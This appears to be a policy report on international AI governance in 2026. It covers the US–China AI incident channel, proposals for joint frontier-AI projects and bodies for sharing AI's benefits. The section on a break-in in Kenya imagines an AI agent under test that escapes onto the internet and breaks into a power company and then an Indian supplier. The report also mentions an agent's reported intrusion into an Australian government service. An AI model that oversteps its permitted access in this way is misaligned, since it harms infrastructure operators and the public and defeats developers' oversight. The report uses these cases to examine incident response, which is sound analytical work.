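The power to convene states is weak in both systems. The WHO's director-general summons a committee of outside experts, decides whether to declare an emergency, and issues recommendations that governments are free to ignore. The nuclear convention gives other states only a right to ask for more information. AI already has a partial equivalent in the UN Security Council, which met on 23 September 2026 for its first briefing specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that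 month, called the meeting. A veto can stop the Council from acting on a subject, though not from discussing it. At the briefing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any "drift toward global governance". The institution that Finland and Norway called for that month would also bring states together.

A second 1986 convention covers technical help in nuclear emergencies and lets a state request experts and equipment. The WHO can send teams if the government agrees. In an AI emergency, the most useful help might come from the developer, which can shut down the agent and hand over its logs, so an AI body would need arrangements with companies as well as governments.

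The last part is a review after the emergency. Review committees under the health regulations examined the responses to the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and COVID-19. The UN's scientific panel on AI has already done something similar in its brief on the OpenAI agents, though it had no formal mandate to investigate.

Neither system punishes a government that hides an accident, and reporting a problem can hurt the country that reports it. South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government might similarly fear that if it reported an AI incident, other countries would block its companies' models.

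### How the United States and China came to agree on a channel

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

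Its replacement took months to arrange. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that after President Trump visited China in May 2026, Beijing announced an AI dialogue without giving a date, and Washington at first issued no matching statement. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would probably take place shortly before Xi's visit to the United States.

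In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommended a standing forum informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argued that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

It is not clear which government first suggested the incident channel. After talks with Chinese officials on the weekend of 19–20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters about the two governments notifying each other of AI incidents with potential implications for national security. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) treated the channel as an American initiative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the AI talks within the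 two sides' trade consultations.

Trump and Xi approved the channel during Xi's state visit of 23–25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
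|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish |

The two texts agree about the channel, and both describe an agreement to create it later. The difference in vocabulary is probably harmless, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. It would matter if anyone used the term to define which emergencies the channel covers, because AI that is not superintelligent can also cause them. According to TechSpot, a chatbot's error in an intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026.

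### What the agreement leaves undefined

Each text covers the channel in one sentence. Neither sentence defines an incident or includes Bessent's qualification about national security. Neither names the office that would send or receive a warning, or sets a deadline for sending one or replying.

Nearly two months later, these gaps remained, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

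The missing operators are a practical worry because a hotline between two capitals is of little use if the person at the other end has no instruction to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

The US and Chinese militaries may end up with a separate communication line. They agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details. Security experts from both countries had asked for a military hotline specifically for accidental or unauthorized AI activity. Neither government had publicly endorsed that idea when the September talks began. It is therefore uncertain which line officials would use if an AI system caused a military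 accident.

### Whether the November talks took place

On 10 November, a week before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent told an audience in New York that the summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. The alert channel was still a plan at that point, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described it as something the dialogue would create.

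Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. A day later, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments keep to this agreement, it goes well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account mentions human control only in general terms.

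Neither account mentions the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. Officials could have met without announcing it, so it is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### An example: a break-in in Kenya

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets onto the internet and breaks into the network of Kenya's electricity company. From there it uses stolen passwords to enter the systems of a supplier in India. The company notices after ten hours and shuts the agent down. Engineers in Nairobi have seen strange logins but don't know where they came from.

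The US–China channel cannot be used until the company tells the US government. Officials in Washington then decide, with no definition to guide them, whether this is an "incident", and tell Beijing if they think it is. Kenya and India are not parties to the agreement and have no right to be told. Washington may well call them as a courtesy, but China could learn of the break-in before the country whose power company it affected. If the agent were Chinese, the United States would be the first to hear.

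This design is reasonable for its purpose of keeping each power from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not help the victim. The wait can also be long. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics service, which OpenAI said had happened in June.

If a multilateral body had rules like the WHO's, the United States would have 48 hours to assess the event. An AI agent breaking into a power company on its own is unusual, and this one has already spread to a second country, so the answer to two of the four questions is yes. The United States would then have 24 hours to notify the secretariat, which would alert Kenya and India. If the United States did not notify the secretariat, Kenya could report the strange logins itself, and the secretariat could ask the United States about them.

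| Who | Under the US–China channel | Under a multilateral body |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Hears from the company | Hears from the company |
| China | Hears from Washington, if Washington considers the incident serious | Hears from the secretariat if it alerts all members |
| Kenya and India | No right to hear | Hear from the secretariat, or directly from Washington |
| Other countries | No right to hear | Hear from the secretariat if they are at risk |

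A 72-hour limit is sensible for a virus that travels by plane, but an AI agent could attack thousands of networks in that time, so a body for AI emergencies would need deadlines of hours rather than days. A detailed alert to every government would reveal the security hole to those that might exploit it, so the body should send the details to the victims first and a general warning to everyone else.

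### Cyber-response teams and incident databases

In practice Kenya would probably turn to its national computer emergency response team. The first such team dates from 1988, when a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled a large share of the early internet. Hundreds of teams now exchange warnings through a global forum called FIRST. Since 2024 the UN has also kept a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for serious cyber incidents, and more than a hundred countries have supplied names for it.

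These networks are the best existing substitute for the duty officer. They work across borders, and they can deal with an intrusion whether a person or an AI agent caused it. But participation is voluntary, and no country has to tell another what its companies' agents have done. The networks are also not much use in an AI emergency that is not a cyberattack, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen.

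Incident databases are even less useful in an emergency. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both draw heavily on press reports, so a case usually appears in them only after journalists know about it. They are more useful for reviews afterwards because they show which kinds of failure recur.

The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for the first report, with the shortest for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Paris Call of November 2026 also covers incident reporting. In the Kenyan example, though, a report to Brussels would reach Nairobi only if someone in Brussels chose to pass it on.

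### How much of an emergency body exists

The US–China channel clearly meets only one of the five conditions for a filled model, the one on membership. Its mandate is a sentence in two separate statements, not a treaty. Its powers would let the two governments warn each other but not coordinate a response with anyone else. Neither government has announced a budget or staff for it, and there is no public evidence that it has carried a warning. The emergency model is at best partly filled, and mostly in statements rather than in practice.

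The cyber networks, by contrast, have people on duty and wide membership, but no mandate for AI emergencies in general and no duty to notify. The UN directory might still be the quickest way to create an emergency body. Its members would have to extend it to AI incidents, agree on what counts as one, and accept an obligation to report them. The reporting obligation would be the hardest step, because the United States and China would have to share information with other countries that they have so far agreed to share only with each other.

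## A joint international project to build frontier AI

A joint project would let several states build frontier AI that few of them could afford alone. Proponents usually call it a "CERN for AI", but they use the name for at least three different things. By December 2026 no such project had trained a frontier model. The two closest attempts are both European. One is a consortium that expects to release a large open model in 2027. The other is a laboratory that seven countries launched on 2 December 2026 but have not yet opened.

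### Three designs with one name

Physicists needed ever larger particle accelerators, which, as Belfield recounts, became too expensive for universities and then for small European countries, so governments pooled their money to create CERN. They paid in stages, deciding on each new accelerator separately. Frontier AI has a similar cost problem, because developers have improved their models largely by training them on bigger clusters of chips.

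The comparison to CERN does not specify what the shared machines would be used for. In the most modest design, scientists use them for their own research. *International AI Institutions* describes several proposals of this kind, including one by LAION, an open-source AI group, for a supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. CERN's own AI strategy also fits this design. It covers data analysis, simulation and detectors, and mentions RAISE, an EU programme that pools resources for AI in science.

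The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would instead study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. They thought companies and governments might underfund this work because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. The project's main difficulty is access to models. Researchers can design many safety tests through the customer interface, but to study a model's internal computations they need its weights, the numbers that training produces, which companies guard closely. Ho and colleagues noted that this research may not require the newest models, which would make access easier to grant. They also worried that the project would draw safety experts away from companies, and suggested joint appointments to address this.

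The review cites Kaushik and Korda, who doubt that a large government project could speed up safety research much. They argue that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, while AI researchers disagree about what safety means and how to achieve it. This is a better argument against expecting one decisive breakthrough than against a shared laboratory, since CERN also houses separate teams with different experiments.

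A frontier project would train the most capable models itself, and the proposals for one differ mainly in who belongs and whether anyone else may compete:

- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty organization that alone could develop the most advanced AI.
- Belfield proposed a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western AI companies.
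- The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants a European project. CFG's *CERN for AI* argues that it could give Europe the computing infrastructure to build its own frontier models.

In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki complained that earlier proposals dealt only with AI in science and academia. Officials can therefore endorse a "CERN for AI" without agreeing to build a frontier model.

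| Design | What participants share | Main proposals | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for scientists | Supercomputers and data | LAION's facility | RAISE |
| Safety research | Researchers, compute, access to companies' models | AI Safety Project | Network of national testing institutes |
| Frontier development | Money, chips, staff, data and the finished model | MAGIC, Belfield's partnership, CFG's European project | The two European projects |

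### What members would put in

Belfield gives the fullest account of who would contribute what. Governments would borrow much of the money and use it to attract more from companies and large investors. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. Britain and Canada would supply researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia could offer plentiful electricity. Big technology companies hold most of the remaining expertise and data, which is one reason Belfield prefers a partnership to a state-run laboratory. Buying those companies would cost trillions of dollars.

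The project would begin with a pilot. Other customers order the current generation of chips well in advance, so the partners would commit to buying the next generation, build a cluster with it and train one frontier model. Roughly every one to two years, they would decide whether to pay for another round. This copies CERN's method of paying in stages, although CERN's members have had far longer to decide on each new machine.

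Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a consortium that would recruit leading experts from many countries, check their backgrounds, divide them into separate teams and forbid them to work on similar projects after leaving. They suggested Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. They conceded that a single secretive laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, and offered a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

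### Who would control the model and its results

CERN is a poor guide for a joint AI project because it publishes its physics, and a rival that copied its results would gain no military advantage. Belfield calls this a serious flaw in the analogy and prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies receive technology and contracts according to how much they pay. The F-35 programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

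In Belfield's partnership, the clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield considered giving each member a veto, counting votes equally, or weighting votes by contribution as the World Bank does. But the US government would probably accept none of these. It would more likely make the decisions itself and consult its allies, who could complain or leave if they disagreed.

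Once the model was finished, the partnership could keep the weights and let users in member countries send requests to the model over the internet. Alternatively, it could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, much as an enrichment plant ships fuel to nuclear power stations. Local copies would respond faster, and countries could adapt them to their own needs, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody passed them on or trained them to do something dangerous.

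MAGIC would keep its model weights on computers cut off from the internet. Its researchers would start with systems about as capable as existing ones and go further only after proving them safe. Members would at first receive discoveries, perhaps in medicine, after a safety check. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that wide membership conflicts with secrecy. They would let many countries join the ban on outside development but give few people access to the most sensitive research.

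CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes leaving ultimate control with the member countries. These would at first be European states and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Membership would have tiers to protect sensitive technology. Two expert boards would advise on whether the project was following its mission and on how to expand and release its work. The project would be a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form that the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, already uses.

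### What would stop others from competing

Under the MAGIC proposal, member governments would ban large training runs outside the consortium by ordering cloud companies to block any above a set limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested should be 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI had already used about 20 times that much to train GPT-4, so the ban would have covered a model that millions of people were using. Members would also restrict chip exports to countries that did not join. *Taking control* (2023), which adopts the same design, argues that a worldwide limit on compute would mean the consortium did not have to race anyone.

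The ban is the weakest part of the proposal, because it needs an enforcement agency, which governments have not created. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address political feasibility in their paper. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries might first impose national bans and later combine these bans in a treaty.

Belfield would use the supply of chips to keep the partnership ahead of outside developers. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Once it had moved on to the next generation, the partnership could sell its old chips to licensed companies. Outside developers could still train models legally, but not frontier ones. The plan depends on the cooperation of companies that can already build frontier models without the partnership.

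CFG's European project would have no such hold over anyone. It would be one more competitor.

### What Europe and other middle powers have built

OpenEuroLLM is a group of European universities, companies and supercomputing centres with a budget of about €37 million. It has trained a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and has worked on one with 32 billion. It publishes its models, data and code. Its work is useful for languages that commercial developers neglect, but its models are far below the frontier.

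The EU's next attempt, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, is much larger. This contest opened in February 2026 to fund a single project to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Entrants had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters. EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won in June. The European Commission promises an open model that will perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities" in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

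That promise is hard to assess from the model's parameter count, which measures its size and not how well its developers have trained it. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, gives a planned size of about 500 billion parameters and an expected release in 2027. The consortium can use up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing power for a year. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said Europe had the skills but needed more investment and had to persuade its own companies to use European systems.

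EUROPA's named members are Domyn and two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer Society, so it is more a publicly supported consortium than an organization of states. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is closer to the CERN model. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission, and it combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit laboratory with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and a start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

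Accounts of the laboratory's purpose differ somewhat. Telecompaper reports that it will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, describes research on new architectures, such as models of the physical world. These aims are compatible, but a laboratory focused on new architectures might never train a large general-purpose model like today's.

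Le Fil IA also gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs (the type of chip most developers use) running day and night. If these were Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022, and the laboratory spent a whole year's allowance on one AI model, it could perform roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about seven times what OpenAI used for its 2023 model GPT-4. Newer chips could perform more, but the laboratory would also need some of the time for other research.

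Other European programmes are larger but have different aims. Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, reported that 19 EU countries would put more than €10 billion into industrial AI. The EU also opened a call in July 2026 for seven very large computing sites, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). These sites could eventually supply a joint project with chips, but they are infrastructure and don't come with a team to build a model.

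Joint efforts outside Europe are smaller. Latam-GPT, led by Chile's national AI centre with partners across Latin America, adapts an open model from Meta instead of training one from scratch. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have supported larger models, but through national programmes.

### The difference in cost

CERN has an annual budget of about 1.3 billion Swiss francs and draws about 200 megawatts at its peak. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then operating, had 946 megawatts for its computers alone. Industry estimates often put the cost of such a centre, including its chips, at $30–50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Colossus 2 would have cost around $30–45 billion, or 20 to 30 years of CERN's budget. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas CERN's main accelerator has been in use since 2008.

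| Project | Money | Power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | About €37 million in total | Uses existing supercomputers |
| EFAI | More than €1 billion to start | About 19 MW, if the chips are H100s |
| CERN | About €1.4 billion a year | About 200 MW at peak |
| EU industrial AI programme | More than €10 billion | Many sites |
| Colossus 2 | Roughly $30–45 billion | 946 MW |
| Amazon's planned capital spending in 2026 | About $200 billion | Many sites |
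| Belfield's projected cluster for 2030 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 5,000 MW |

The EFAI laboratory's computing capacity, measured by power, is about one-fiftieth of Colossus 2's. The estimate of EFAI's power uses Belfield's figure of 27 megawatts for a centre with 16,000 H100s. If the initial billion euros has to last five years, the laboratory will have about €200 million a year, one-seventh of CERN's budget.

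Belfield forecast that a training run for the "GPT-6" generation would cost $1–10 billion and the cluster $10–100 billion, with both figures growing tenfold in each later generation. The estimate for Colossus 2 falls within the cluster range. Rising costs strengthen the case for sharing them, but they also raise the minimum that a joint project must spend to be useful. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering CERN-inspired proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years, which would have been enough for a serious attempt. The initiative that the seven countries launched in 2026 has about a hundredth of that sum.

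### Would it concentrate power or speed up the race?

A project that absorbed its rivals would put the most capable AI under one authority. Belfield estimated that the allied partnership might eventually cut Western frontier projects from about four to one. Fewer people would then decide what to build, mistakes in the shared approach would affect everyone, and a government might use the system against its domestic opponents.

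Belfield replies that rising costs are concentrating power anyway, and that a partnership is safer than a single national project because several parliaments would debate the spending and a leader could not easily plan something drastic in secret when allies and companies had to take part. The comparison is persuasive, but less so for a partnership in which Washington makes the decisions. The allies' main check on Washington would be to leave, and by then they would have paid for clusters in the United States. MAGIC has a similar gap, because Hausenloy and colleagues promise democratic oversight of AI in *Taking control* but do not set out how members would vote.

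The other danger is that a large project without China would frighten it into going faster, stealing the technology or threatening force. Belfield thinks a joint US–Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage, and offers two replies to this danger. First, a commanding lead would give the allies time to work on safety. Second, they could show China redacted risk assessments and let it verify how much compute they were using, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear weapons. The first reply fails if China catches up. The second would help in either case, but the partners would have to open some of their most secret work to a rival.

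Hausenloy and colleagues would avoid a race between the United States and China by bringing both into MAGIC, which is the better solution if both would agree to it. A European project could also encourage a race, since it would add a competitor instead of merging existing ones, but with the compute announced so far, it is unlikely to make American or Chinese developers speed up.

Belfield ranked the allied partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities. The partnership came first on five (including safety and legitimacy), second on security and last on feasibility.

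### Applying the test

Neither MAGIC nor Belfield's partnership has a mandate, members or money. The table applies the five conditions to the two European projects.

| Condition | EUROPA | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | To build an open frontier model, after winning an EU contest | To set up a joint research laboratory, from seven states and the Commission |
| United States and China as members | No | No |
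| Compute and staff to train frontier models | Unproven; up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing for a year | Not with the compute announced so far |
| Budget and staff | Public computing time and the consortium's own staff | More than €1 billion; laboratory not yet open |
| Work begun | Yes, with release expected in 2027 | Launched, but operations start in 2027 |

Compute matters most here, and the absence of American and Chinese members matters little. EUROPA could still qualify as a frontier project if its model performs close to the best ones in 2027, but it would be a project with public support, not one that states run together. EFAI has the right kind of membership but far too little computing capacity, and companies will probably have built even larger data centres by the time it opens.

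## An organization to spread the benefits of AI

Most countries will not build a frontier model, alone or with partners. A benefit-distribution organization would give them a share of what others build. The two attempts that have gone furthest are UN Secretary-General António Guterres's ongoing effort to raise a global fund for AI and WAICO, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. WAICO has a founding agreement and a host city but no known budget, and by December 2026 it had no visible programmes of its own.

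### Models, computing power, skills and money

Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants an AI assistant that answers nurses' questions in Bemba, one of the country's main languages. The ministry can pay a company for access to a closed model, or download an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. It then needs computing power to adapt the model and run it for hundreds of clinics. It also needs medical texts and recordings in Bemba, engineers to train the model on them, and nurses to check the answers. Money can buy most of this, but the ministry would have to keep paying for computing every month, even after a grant ran out.

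| Benefit | How an organization could share it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Cheaper access to closed models, or copies of the weights | Weak performance in local languages; misuse of capable models |
| Computing power | Shared data centres, or credits with cloud companies | Electricity, maintenance, chips that soon become outdated |
| Skills and data | Courses, joint research, local-language datasets | Keeping trained people in the country |
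| Money | Grants or loans | Running costs after the grant ends |

Companies already give capable models away without any international body. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, describes how DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies release open-weight models. García Herrero argues that in poorer countries the models' low cost matters more than the last percentage point on a benchmark. But competition leaves these companies with very little profit, so they may not be able to keep giving models away.

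Access to closed frontier models, by contrast, depends on the company and its government. In the same collection, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, mentions that the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. A foreign clinic that relied on such a model could lose access because of a US government decision.

### The Frontier AI Collaborative and its precedents

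The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 could deal with all four. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, then buy access from frontier developers or pay them to build suitable systems. It would set prices that poorer users could afford and work with local businesses and governments on education and infrastructure. Ho and colleagues also wanted it to obtain deeper access than companies normally sell, since developers often restrict what customers can do with a model to stop rivals from imitating it.

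Their closest precedent is Gavi, which buys vaccines for low-income countries. One of its methods is the advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that companies do not yet supply in sufficient quantity. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to such a scheme for pneumococcal vaccines. Manufacturers agreed to supply the vaccines for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and Gavi paid a bonus on roughly the first fifth of the doses to help cover the cost of new factories. In an AI version, a buyer might promise to pay for ten million medical consultations in Bemba from any developer whose model passed a test set by Zambian doctors. The buyer would have to keep testing, because a developer can change its model at any time.

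The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, another of their precedents, lets recipients decide more. Countries propose programmes, independent experts review the proposals, and later payments depend partly on results. This approach would suit AI quite well, because a ministry in Lusaka knows better than a donor whether its clinics lack a model, a data centre or a reliable power supply.

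The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to guarantee countries a supply of reactor fuel so that they have less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also produce material for a bomb. It keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel one large reactor, for countries that cannot buy fuel elsewhere and have accepted IAEA inspections. Voluntary contributions of about $150 million paid for the bank, and a third of the money came from a private charity.

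Ho and colleagues suggested a similar bargain as a second, more speculative purpose for the Collaborative. Countries that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use would get access to safe, advanced models. The researchers also thought a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI might make a race between the great powers less dangerous, since each country would lose less by falling behind.

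"International Institutions for Advanced AI" questions whether the Collaborative would be an effective way to promote development. According to the paper, the obstacles in poor countries "run much deeper than access alone" and would be expensive to remove.

### Sharing capable models without spreading danger

The fuel bank works because reactor fuel cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and an enrichment plant is hard to build in secret. General-purpose AI has no comparable separation between safe and dangerous forms. A model that can find security holes in a power company's software is equally useful to the company's engineers and to an attacker.

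The risk the organization would create depends on what it shares. If nurses use the model through an interface, the operator can refuse some requests and close accounts, but Ho and colleagues point out that outsiders may still be able to imitate a widely available model or copy its weights from the systems that deliver it. If the organization shares the weights themselves, a recipient can train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the copy. A model that only reads chest X-rays carries much less risk, but it also does much less for a country.

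The conflict is greatest where the Collaborative would be most useful for safety. Ho and colleagues wanted it to give experts a head start in studying new threats, and to use its models to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure or detect disinformation. They acknowledged that any system capable enough for this work would probably be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposed that the Frontier AI Collaborative have a clear mandate, members who understood the risks, and tight limits on where model weights could go. It also suggested that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Each of these measures would make the organization safer but limit who benefits from it. Some excluded governments would rule people who badly need the benefits, and it would be hard to keep politics out of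 decisions about which governments are peaceful.

The objection is much weaker for open-weight models, since anyone who wants to misuse one can already download it. An organization could offer computing time, local data and training around such models without adding much danger, and could even reduce it by testing them. Blablová notes that researchers have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" (prompt in ways that bypass their safeguards) than comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing.

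### The UN's global fund

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended seven arrangements in 2024, including a global fund. The fund would accept money from governments and private donors, as well as contributions in kind such as computing time. It would use them to provide shared computing, datasets, testing tools and models for development projects.

Governments did not create the fund when they adopted the Global Digital Compact. They asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of financing AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries, taking the advisory body's idea into account. Voluntary financing would not come from UN members' mandatory dues. Guterres reported back in 2025. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power, an amount he said was less than 1% of the annual revenue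 of a single technology company.

It is unclear how much of the $3 billion donors have pledged, or whether they have paid any of it. In the Bridgetown Call to Action, participants at the November 2026 summit in Barbados still urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, Xinhua reported.

The fund would also compete for shrinking aid budgets. Gavi raised a little over $9 billion in 2025 against a target of $11.9 billion, and the Global Fund raised $11.3 billion against a target of $18 billion. Both could show donors how many lives they had saved, while an AI fund has no such record yet. It might, however, appeal to technology companies that have given little to health programmes.

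France, several foundations and a few companies launched Current AI, a smaller fund outside the UN, at the Paris summit in February 2025. They started with $400 million in commitments and hoped to reach $2.5 billion within five years. The fund supports open data and tools that serve the public interest. But it is a partnership of donors, and governments have not given it the job of supplying AI to countries that lack it.

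### How WAICO came about

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Guterres attended the ceremony, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

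Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records the signings. By 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

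SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 by region: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's population and territory. The population estimate looks a little high, since national figures add up to about 40%. More than two-fifths of those people live in China. The list includes Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Zambia, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU member.

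The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government then adopted a resolution accepting the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, Казаков (2026) reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. If Russia has given that notice, only one more country needs to ratify. It is uncertain whether a third had done so by early December.

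### What the agreement provides for

According to an article-by-article review by the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), the agreement covers only civilian AI and seeks, among other aims, to narrow the "AI divide" by making AI technology and services more accessible. Several of WAICO's functions would help distribute AI. It is to build a platform that matches supply with demand among its members, help them build AI skills and institutions, and encourage joint work on open-source AI. It is also meant to align members' strategies, rules and technical standards, which is closer to the work of a standards body.

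The matching platform could work in several ways. For example, a Chinese company might offer a speech model through it, and Zambia might ask for one. If Zambia then bought the model at the normal price, WAICO would have arranged a sale, which may be useful but would do very little to spread the benefits of AI.

WAICO has two organs, a Council of all members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 countries joined, 26 would make a quorum, and at a meeting of that size 18 votes could settle a disputed question. Because the threshold for entry into force is low, WAICO could start with very few members. Magliveras warns that with only three, it could in effect become a bilateral arrangement.

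Members will pay annual contributions on a scale that uses the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may also consider each country's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. It can also keep lawful revenue from cooperative projects. A rich donor could therefore pay for the early programmes, but the rules don't guarantee that anyone will.

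China has made some offers of its own. According to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), the notes to a podcast from Tsinghua University, the results of the July conference included 5,000 places on specialized AI courses for developing countries. That would be fewer than 40 places each if about 130 developing countries shared them equally. Blablová adds that Xi promised centres for cooperation with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings.

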